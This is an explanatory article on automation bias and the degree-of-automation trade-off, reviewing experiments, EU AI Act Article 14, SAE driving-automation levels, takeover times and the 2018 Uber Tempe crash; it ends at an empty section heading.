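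Holmberg and colleagues object that even after deciding for themselves, people receive a finished conclusion and have to reason backward from it to the evidence, which can introduce biases of its own. People may also anchor on their first answer, so a doctor who has just entered "dehydration" may defend that diagnosis even when the software correctly identifies septic shock.

Forced judgment therefore best suits decisions that are important, fairly infrequent and not too urgent. It does little to prevent omission errors, because if the software raises no alert, nothing prompts the doctor to make a judgment.

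### Making people accountable

Mosier and colleagues made some of the pilots in their study accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who reported *feeling* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, whatever the experimenters had told them.

The researchers found this pattern only when they went back through the data, and it may arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Skitka's first experiment has the same limitation. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong advice (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events (0.44), but those feelings were not randomly assigned.

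An employer can make employees accountable much more easily than it can make them feel accountable. Adding a second reviewer may weaken that feeling, since each person can assume the other has checked. In Skitka's experiment, pairs did no better than people working alone, although the second member also had a stack of multiplication problems to do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, particularly when it supplies information or recommendations for a human decision. A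 separate article requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest.

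Awareness alone probably does not prevent automation bias. Skitka's students knew that the aid made mistakes and even overestimated how often, and a lesson on automation bias did not change their omission errors. The physicians in the GPT-4o trial had taken a 20-hour course. Awareness also does not remove competing tasks, which seem to be a large part of the problem.

Laux and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, although over-reliance also depends on where people use the system. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it does not control how many patients each nurse has or how long a doctor gets per case. It is also hard to establish in court whether an overseer was "aware" of a bias at the time. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should require awareness or regulate the risk of over-reliance directly.

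Article 14 as a whole requires more than awareness. Baum and Laux interpret it as requiring overseers to be really prepared and able to intervene, which would rule out a trained overseer who has no time to look at the evidence. Their reading would also matter for people who tire of approving an AI agent's actions one after another. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires at least two people to verify each match separately. Skitka's pairs shared one screen and one aid, so their poor results do not show that separate checks would fail. But if both checkers see the system's proposed match before they compare the faces, they may well make the same mistake.

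## Does performance change when the machine starts recommending actions?

A hospital buying diagnostic software has to decide whether the software should only diagnose or also recommend treatment. Both products are augmentation, but many researchers expect people to cope much worse with the failure of a machine that recommends actions than with the failure of one that only assesses the situation.

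This expectation is part of a broader hypothesis called the routine-failure trade-off. The hypothesis is that a higher degree of automation (higher levels, later stages or both) gives better results while the machine works and worse results when it fails. It is also called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In slides for a NASA talk, Wickens links a loss of situation awareness with people's poor response to failures.

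Most early experiments compared a single form of automation with manual control, so they could not test whether benefits and problems grow together as automation increases. Such a test needs at least two degrees of automation, and few researchers ran one before the 1990s.

### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence for the trade-off is a meta-analysis from 2014. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe its selection criteria in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation). Each study had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task, along with either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure. Eighteen studies qualified, and in fourteen of them the participants were students.

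Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the 2014 team worked with rankings. Within each study, it ranked the systems from least to most automated and again by results. It counted two systems as tied unless the difference in their results was statistically significant. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way.

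Suppose a study compares three systems, A, B and C, in order of increasing automation. People do equally well with A and B, and significantly better with C. There are three pairs to compare. In two of them (A and C, B and C) the more automated system gives the better result, and in none does it give the worse one. The remaining pair is tied on results. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by a term that adjusts for ties:

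τ = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 0.816

The 3 is the number of pairs of systems that differ in automation, and the 2 is the number that differ in results. If C had been significantly worse than the others, tau would have been −0.816. In a study with two systems, tau is 1 or −1 if they differ significantly.

The team averaged these values across studies:

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
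| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the trade-off predicts, but some are better supported than others. Twelve of the sixteen studies of routine performance found a benefit, and only one found the opposite. Five of the nine studies of return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task alone after the automation stops, found a loss.

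The workload result is the weakest of the four. Six studies found that more automation reduced workload, four found no effect, and two found a strong increase. The published p is 0.056, but the published test statistic (t = −1.28 across 12 studies) corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11. The situation awareness result is barely significant. It also combines direct measures, such as questions asked while a simulation is paused, with errors such as following wrong advice, which people can make for reasons other than poor situation awareness.

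The meta-analysis gives fairly good evidence about the direction of the trade-off in laboratory tasks, but almost none about its size. Its average tau of −0.34 does not mean that people did a third worse, because a study in which extra automation slowed people by two seconds counts as much as one in which it slowed them by two minutes. Small studies will also often produce a zero just because they cannot detect a difference.

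### The boundary between assessing and acting

The 2014 analysis also tested whether the trade-off gets worse at a particular point on the scale. Six of the studies compared systems on either side of the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. In those six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, which is close to the worst possible value.

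To explain this, the team proposed that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of what is going on. A doctor who has spent the evening picking treatments has had to consider how the patient responds to each one, and can use that knowledge if the software stops. The team advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

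The figure of −0.90 for failure has influenced later work, but it seems to depend on only two of the six studies, because the others reported no return-to-manual result. The two taus were −0.816 and −1, which average −0.908. Both studies came from one research group in Berlin, two of whose members were also on the 2014 team. The other four studies contributed only to the figure for routine performance.

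The formula gives −0.816 when two of three systems are tied and the most automated one is worse. It therefore matters which two were tied, and the results of the original experiment show which they were.

### The Berlin experiment

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system in a remote space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When a fault occurred, the student had to diagnose it, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Students also recorded carbon dioxide readings and responded to a signal on the screen.

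One group of 14 worked by hand throughout. The other three groups, also of 14, each had a different aid:

- **Diagnosis:** the aid named the fault, and the student planned and carried out the response.
- **Recommendation:** the aid also listed the right actions, which the student carried out.
- **Execution:** the aid also carried out the actions once the student approved.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three groups had their aids in the middle three. Near the end of the fourth block, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time.

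| | Diagnosis | Recommendation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control in the last block, compared with the first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

In one of the two studies behind the −0.90, students whose aid had recommended actions later controlled the system by hand about as well as those whose aid had only diagnosed faults. Only the group whose aid had also carried out the actions did worse. This puts the loss one step later than the boundary between diagnosis and recommendation, which the study is supposed to support.

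Even this loss was small, and Manzey and colleagues called the signs of it weak. They obtained a significant result (p < 0.05) by comparing the execution group with the diagnosis and recommendation groups combined. The students in the execution group had also practised less, since they had not stabilised the oxygen by hand for three blocks, while everyone else had done so at every fault. Lack of practice could explain the result without any special effect of handing over decisions. The execution group's ability to diagnose faults did not suffer measurably.

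According to Manzey and colleagues, Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study also found that people had trouble returning to manual control, particularly after using aids that carried out actions. However, in a 2002 experiment by Bernd Lorenz and colleagues, with essentially the same life-support task, students performed better manually after using an aid that acted unless vetoed than students whose aid only recommended actions. Those with the more automated aid had spent more time checking its diagnoses, but the veto period gave them a fixed amount of time to do so, which makes the two aids hard to compare.

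### When the recommendation is wrong

A machine can fail by stopping, in which case the person needs to be able to do the work without it. It can also fail by giving wrong advice, which the person first has to notice. A doctor who could choose the right treatment alone might still give the wrong drug because the software recommended it.

The best evidence that performance changes when a machine starts recommending actions comes from cases where its advice is wrong. In a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, airline pilots had to deal with ice building up on the wings or the tail, which call for different responses. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and the other also told them what to do. Compared with no aid, both led to more correct responses when they were accurate and fewer when they were inaccurate. Inaccurate information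 did more harm when the aid also recommended a response. Pilots often followed the recommendation even though the movement of the aircraft contradicted it.

In 2007, Ericka Rovira and colleagues found that wrong advice in a military command task reduced the accuracy of people's decisions most when the aid recommended a specific action as the best one.

One plausible reason is that a person given only a diagnosis still has to decide what to do, which gives them another chance to notice that the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor wrongly told that a bleeding patient has septic shock still has to choose a treatment, and may look at the patient again before doing so. A doctor who is also given the name of a drug can order it immediately.

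The Berlin experiment did not show this pattern. About the same number of students followed the wrong diagnosis with each of the three aids, whereas only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the aids. The results may also have been similar because the mistake was in the diagnosis, which all three aids supplied and the students had to accept or reject before any aid acted.

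Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. A hospital log showing that a doctor opened the blood tests is therefore poor evidence that the doctor checked the diagnosis.

The experiments suggest that where to draw a boundary depends on whether the concern is bad advice or a breakdown. Recommending an action seems riskier than giving an assessment when the advice is wrong, though only a handful of experiments support this. The clearest loss of performance after a breakdown comes when the machine had also been doing the work.

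### Robotic arms, air traffic and weapons

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) studied 36 people operating a simulation of a robotic arm in space. One form of automation recommended which cameras to use, and another controlled the arm's path. Automation at later stages improved performance and reduced workload while it was reliable, but its failures had severe consequences. Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage seemed preferable.

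The experiment supports the trade-off well, but it does not show that a medium degree of automation is best for other tasks. The 2014 meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, and so no general optimum. The right degree also depends on how often the machine fails, which differs greatly between a prototype robot and a mature autopilot.

A decade later, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control. Half used an aid that highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, but had to work out for themselves whether the aircraft would come too close. The other half used automation that resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft higher. Both systems missed the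 same six of 30 conflicts.

Students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. They fixed about as many of the missed conflicts in the end (p = 0.14 for the difference). But students who used the highlighting intervened more often between aircraft that were not in conflict.

This is better evidence for the trade-off than most of the studies in the meta-analysis, because of its size and because it gives the loss in seconds. But it doesn't show which level of automation causes the slowdown to begin, because the simpler aid highlighted information, the more advanced one carried out actions, and neither tested recommendations alone. The slowdown could begin when a machine recommends an altitude or only when it moves the aircraft.

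The results also fit poorly with one explanation of the trade-off, that automation harms recovery by leaving people with too little to do. With either system, students were less likely to fix a missed conflict when their workload rose above their own average. Griffiths and colleagues had not found this in an earlier experiment, so the effect may not be reliable.

A designer can also supply both kinds of help at once. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports that highlighting could help people catch failures of more advanced automation, as long as the highlighting was reliable. When both failed, people did worse, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. A hospital that adds a simple alarm to catch bad recommendations should therefore make sure that the alarm and the recommendations do not depend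 on the same sensor.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, studied automating the decision to release a weapon, which many people think a machine should never make. Twelve pilots flew a simulator by hand, monitored lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer released it. Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster when they kept the release decision (3.28 seconds versus 3.81), but followed their flight path more accurately under full automation.

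Hancock took the results as support for leaving the release of weapons to pilots. The results support this only weakly, because the gain in one task came with a loss in another, and monitoring times under manual control did not differ significantly from those under automation. The experiment also did not test how well pilots attacked targets by hand after the automation failed. There are strong moral and legal reasons to keep a person in charge of a weapon, but they do not depend on these results.

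*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task. "Consensual operation" and "high automation" produced the best overall results. This fits the trade-off's prediction that more automation improves routine performance. It is only weak evidence against the prediction that more automation worsens performance during failures, because a gain in normal work can hide that loss in an overall score.

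No later meta-analysis seems to have repeated the 2014 comparison with newer studies. Johnson's 2025 meta-analysis covers adaptive automation, which is a different topic.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students learn in a few hours. They doubt that it holds for professionals in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning went back to the four studies in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students:

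| Study | Participants | Routine performance | Return to manual | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military personnel, not experts in the task | −0.816 | Not reported | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Military personnel | 0 | Not reported | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | +1 | Not reported | Not reported |

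The table shows little sign of a trade-off, but a zero means only that a study found no significant difference, and two of the studies were very small. Calhoun's had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell's had three for each degree of automation. The only return-to-manual result comes from the air traffic controllers. Wrong recommendations hurt pilots' performance more than wrong assessments did in Sarter and Schroeder's study, which is the most relevant finding about professionals but isn't in the table.

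Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), with eight licensed three-person operating crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews worked through operating procedures with software that offered four degrees of support, the lowest being manual. While they tested a set of relief valves, one stuck open. The crew could deal with it by closing a second valve on the same line. Later the reactor shut down automatically, the relief valves opened again, and the same fault returned.

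The crews' measured awareness rose with the degree of automation, and neither their handling of the fault nor their workload changed significantly. Under the trade-off, crews with more automation should have had lower awareness and handled the fault worse.

The operators were less positive. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning show that as automation increased, crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and poorer cooperation with the software, and both effects were statistically clear. The same slides describe an earlier nuclear experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without measurable harm during failures. Most of its participants were engineers working alone, so it is weaker evidence about licensed crews.

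### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 experiment was no proper test of the trade-off, for five reasons.

Their most important objection is that the failure was in the valve, while the trade-off concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives a wrong answer. If a drip line comes loose and the software correctly reports it, a nurse with more software may well do better. The objection is strong, but the case is less clear than that. With the valve stuck open, the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met, so the crew lost the software's help at that point even though nothing in the software had broken.

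They also objected to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning have defended the measure as suited to control rooms, where freezing the simulation is disruptive. Still, ratings made afterward cannot show what the crew knew when the valve stuck, so the reported rise in awareness is the least convincing part of the experiment.

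Wickens and colleagues pointed out that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning then added data from two more scenarios in the same series, but the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect. That figure depends on the effect size they assumed, but the extra data make a large effect on these tasks unlikely.

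The remaining objections were that the experiment did not measure routine performance and that the operators' own ratings deserved more weight. Without routine results, the experiment can test the predicted loss during failures but not the whole trade-off. The ratings deserve some weight because experienced operators may notice strain before it affects their results, but the ratings may also reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system.

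In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. They and the hypothesis's defenders disagree partly about how general it is. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, so a well-run experiment that doesn't find the effect counts heavily against it. Its defenders treat it as a tendency that depends on competing tasks, display design and training. Their reading is more realistic but less useful to an engineer, who needs to know in advance whether the effect will appear in a particular control room.

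A later count of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents collected by Gawron attributed 58% to pilots being out of the loop or lacking situation awareness, so professionals in complex settings clearly do have these problems. But accident records like these leave out the flights on which pilots coped, so they cannot show whether the problems become more common as the degree of automation rises.

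### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the valve led to a broader one. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson published "The failure to grasp automation failure", which *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes as a comprehensive analysis of earlier definitions. They argued that experiments had concentrated too heavily on sudden, unexplained losses of a function. They proposed three categories, which on the ward would look like this:

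- **Elementary failures.** The pump loses power or its software crashes.
- **Systemic failures.** The pump works as designed, but a slipped sensor feeds it a false pressure.
- **Breakdowns in interaction.** The pump has switched to another mode, and nothing on the screen makes that clear.

The journal published the article with fifteen commentaries. Several commentators welcomed the idea of more realistic failures. Skraaning and Jamieson pointed out in their reply that none had defended the usual laboratory failures as representative of real work. Even some defenders of the trade-off accepted that the stuck valve resembled many failures in real automated systems, which weakens the main objection to the nuclear experiment.

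Critics answered that the categories overlap, and that nobody had shown that people respond differently to each. Unless people do, the categories can't help predict performance. A nurse may respond the same way whether a wrong dose came from a bad sensor or bad code. But a slipped sensor is less obvious than a crashed pump, so there is good reason to expect a difference in how quickly the nurse notices. Skraaning and Jamieson have begun testing how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures.

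The exchange also raised a problem with most of the experiments in the meta-analysis. Experimenters usually make automation fail at random a fixed number of times, but in real work failures often have a pattern that experienced people learn. A nurse may know that the pressure sensor slips whenever someone turns the patient, and watch the pump closely then. Random failures take away that advantage and may make professionals look worse than they are.

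Systems also fail far more often in laboratory experiments than in real work. The students in Griffiths's experiment met six failures in ninety minutes, whereas a nurse might see one in a year. People often miss a system's first failure and do better at later ones, so an experiment that averages performance across several failures may underestimate the harm from a rare one. These two flaws bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

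### Choosing between two systems

A hospital has to buy software before this question is settled, but it can work out how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose system A gives only a diagnosis, and system B also recommends treatment. With system A, the daily loss from staff time and ordinary mistakes is 10 units when it works, and the loss is 100 on a day when it fails. With system B, the loss is only 6 when it works, because it saves the doctors time, but 500 when it fails, because they are less likely to catch the problem.

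If each system fails on a share *p* of days, the average daily costs are

A: 10(1 − p) + 100p

B: 6(1 − p) + 500p.

The two are equal when 4(1 − p) = 400p, which gives p = 4/404, or about 1%. B is the better choice below that rate, and A is better above it.

| Days with a failure | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.09 | 6.49 |
| 0.5% | 10.45 | 8.47 |
| 1% | 10.90 | 10.94 |
| 2% | 11.80 | 15.88 |

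More generally, if B saves *r* on a normal day and costs *f* more than A on a day with a failure, the break-even rate is r / (r + f). This rate is sensitive to *f*, the quantity researchers know least about. If a failure of B cost 250 instead of 500, the hospital could accept failures on up to 2.6% of days. If it cost 1,000, the limit would be about 0.4%.

The meta-analysis cannot be used to estimate *f*, because a ranking does not show how much worse one system is than another. A result such as the 12.1-second delay in the air traffic experiment is more useful, since a hospital could estimate how a similar delay would affect a patient. The hospital would still have to test its own staff, preferably with rare failures of the kind the software is likely to have.

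The two systems may also fail at different rates. B can go wrong wherever A can, and it can also recommend the wrong action after a correct diagnosis. If A fails on 0.5% of days, it costs 10.45 a day on average, and B costs less than that as long as it fails on fewer than about 0.9% of days. A buyer who tested only the accuracy of B's diagnoses would not know whether its failure rate was below that threshold.

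## Drivers who supervise automated cars

Drivers have far less training than licensed reactor crews, and when a car's automation fails they may have only seconds to respond. Their job is usually described using a six-level scale that SAE International, an engineering association, publishes as standard J3016. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The international standards body ISO plans to revise its equivalent version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

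### Six levels, three questions

The levels depend mainly on who steers and brakes, who watches the road and responds to what happens there, and who is the fallback. The fallback is whoever must take over or stop the car safely when the automation fails or reaches its design limits.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
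| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person in the car, when alerted |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system works. A level 4 system might drive in one city or on one company's campus, while a level 5 system could drive on any road a human driver could manage.

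The level applies to the feature in use, so it can change several times during a trip. A driver might use level 1 cruise control on the way to a motorway, a level 3 system in a traffic jam, and no automation for the last mile. Automatic emergency braking has no level, because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job.

A feature's level can't be determined by testing alone, because it depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and told people to do. A driver who watches a film with a level 2 system engaged is neglecting the job but is still the "driver" under the standard. The scale therefore defines people's responsibilities, and only research can show how they actually behave.

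### Watching the road and being on call

At level 2, the car may steer and brake well for an hour and then fail to react to a stalled lorry. The car may give no warning, because the software may not have detected anything wrong. The driver has to notice the lorry unaided, and so has to continuously monitor a machine that rarely fails, a task Bainbridge thought people did badly.

A level 3 driver may look away and do something else, but must respond to a takeover request. The driver must also react to obvious mechanical faults even without a request, so sleeping is not allowed. This job is closer to being on call, since it demands much less attention until the driver has to take over. At that point, the driver may have to put down a book and work out what several nearby cars are doing.

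A level 2 driver who supervises the car properly already knows what the traffic is doing when something goes wrong. If they look away, they know as little about the traffic as a level 3 driver, and they can't count on the car to warn them.

Drivers easily confuse levels 2 and 3. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, though no level 3 car had yet reached the European market. It also cites research which found that drivers felt less responsible for safety when a system's name contained "auto" instead of "assist". Some newer level 2 systems feel even more like level 3 because they let drivers take their hands off the wheel and may start lane changes themselves.

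Specialists have trouble with the categories too. Kim and colleagues list lane keeping assistance as level 1, but the standard excludes it, apparently because the two documents use the name for different functions. The main clarification in the standard's 2021 edition was to the line between levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The line between levels 2 and 3 matters more to the person in the driver's seat, because it determines whether they may stop watching the road.

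Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has proposed telling the public about three modes instead: assisted, automated and autonomous. In assisted driving, which covers levels 1 and 2, the driver stays fully responsible. These modes seem a better guide for drivers, though engineers would still need the finer distinctions.

### Workload and attention

In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (2014), De Winter, Happee and colleagues compared manual driving with two degrees of automation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. In what they called highly automated driving, the system controls both steering and speed.

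| | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a screen in the car, relative to manual | 100% | 112% | 261% |

Cruise control reduced workload by about 5 points, and automating steering as well reduced it by another 16. De Winter and colleagues had expected the larger drop from automating steering. A driver who steers has to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds or so, which leaves little time for anything else. Once the car steers itself, the driver can look away for much longer without leaving the lane.

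Automation improved drivers' situation awareness if they were motivated or instructed to look for things around them, but if they gave their spare attention to other tasks, their awareness was worse than in manual driving.

These averages cover more than level 2, because De Winter and colleagues included any system that automated both steering and speed, whether or not the driver had to keep watching. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies of level 2 driving with 1,482 participants, and excluded studies that tested only level 3. In the table, differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the measure was higher during partial automation than during manual driving.

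| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Other activities, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Other activities, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Workload did not differ overall, but the measures disagreed somewhat. Drivers tended to rate their workload as lower with automation, but the difference was not significant. It was significant, and fairly large, in studies that gave drivers a second task both with and without automation. In reaction-time tests, however, drivers responded a little more slowly with automation on. Researchers usually take slower responses as a sign of higher workload, but boredom can also slow people down.

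Drivers' ratings in the 2014 review probably fell so much partly because the review included systems that drivers did not have to watch constantly. Supervising a level 2 car still takes effort, even though the driver's hands and feet have less to do.

The increase in looking away is the best-supported result in the 2025 analysis. It appeared for glances at the instrument panel and for glances elsewhere off the road, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias. The evidence for an increase in other activities, such as texting or using the radio, is much weaker. That result came mostly from three simulator samples, the seven samples from real roads showed no significant increase, and there were signs of publication bias. The analysis does not prove that level 2 systems make ordinary drivers pick up their phones.

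Longer studies suggest that habits may change with experience. One study recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the system active, they spent more time looking away and were more likely to browse on their phones, though they were no more likely to do other activities overall. In another study, which followed ten drivers for four weeks, drivers handled their phones more under automation only in the second part. A single drive with an experimenter in the car could easily miss such a change.

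### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is usually the interval between a request to take control and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. If the car makes no request, researchers may measure from when the hazard appears. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost twenty, so the overall average is a poor predictor for any particular car or situation.

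Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing something that required their eyes. They also took longer if the request appeared only on a screen, without a sound or vibration, or if they had not already gone through a takeover in the same experiment. The last result suggests that drivers may respond more slowly in real cars, where months may pass between emergencies.

Drivers who take over faster do not necessarily take over better. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse and checked the traffic around them less. A driver who swerves after one second may hit a car in the next lane, while one who takes three seconds may look first and then brake smoothly.

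Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after they resumed control. Measuring only the time until a driver's hands touch the wheel leaves out nearly all of this period.

How much warning a level 3 car should give depends more on the slowest drivers' response times than on the average. If 1% of drivers need more than ten seconds to take over, a system that allows ten seconds will get no response in time to about 100 of every 10,000 requests. The car therefore needs something safe to do when nobody responds. United Nations rules for level 3 motorway systems normally require the car to wait at least ten seconds after a request before it begins to stop itself. Stopping in a motorway lane is risky, but much less so than carrying on with nobody in control.

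### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Uber intended the software to do all the driving on mapped routes but relied on a paid operator to watch the road and intervene, so the operator's duties were much like those of a level 2 driver.

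| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approached at about 44 mph | Looked down towards a mobile phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian, but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed the classification repeatedly and discarded her earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision, held back braking for one second and gave no alert | Still looking down |
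| 1 | Still holding back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer left |

Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe. So the alert came a fifth of a second before impact, far too late for anyone to react. The design relied on the operator to notice the danger without a warning.

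The NTSB calculated that even an attentive operator would have had only two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond. It concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator had been streaming a television show throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds at one point, and nothing happened. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and so had many chances to learn that looking away usually had no consequences.

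The NTSB called the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That is plausible, but phone records show that the show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the operator did not gradually lose attention during a dull drive. Complacency from earlier trips could explain the decision to stream a show at work, but so could ordinary rule-breaking by someone who did not expect to get caught, and one crash is not enough evidence to tell which.

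Uber's role is clearer. The company had put two operators in each car until about five months before the crash, when it gave both jobs to one person. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided a collision in 17 of them. The simulation assumed ideal sensor performance, but it suggests that a simple automatic backup could have protected the pedestrian better than a person who had to watch for hours.

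After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring attentiveness in real time and kept Volvo's braking active.

### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers use two main methods to check that level 2 drivers are supervising the car. A sensor in the steering system can detect a hand on the wheel, and a camera can follow the driver's head and eyes. The camera measures attention more directly, since someone can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. Neither method can detect whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.

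After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers of level 2 systems find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged, and alert those who were not. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, rated the safeguards in 14 partially automated systems. It rated 11 poor, 2 marginal and 1 acceptable. Besides cameras and sensors, the ratings covered features such as whether a system would still work with the driver's seat belt undone. The ratings were based on design features rather than crashes, so they cannot show how many injuries better safeguards would prevent.

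Alerts change what drivers do. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and learned to respond sooner to its reminders, so fewer reminders escalated. But some also fitted other activities in between reminders. Touching the wheel at every reminder satisfies the system, but a driver who does so may still miss a stalled lorry.

Driver monitoring is probably more useful if the car responds immediately to what it detects. Uber's camera recorded the Tempe operator repeatedly looking down, but nobody watched the video until after the crash, when it became evidence.

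### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

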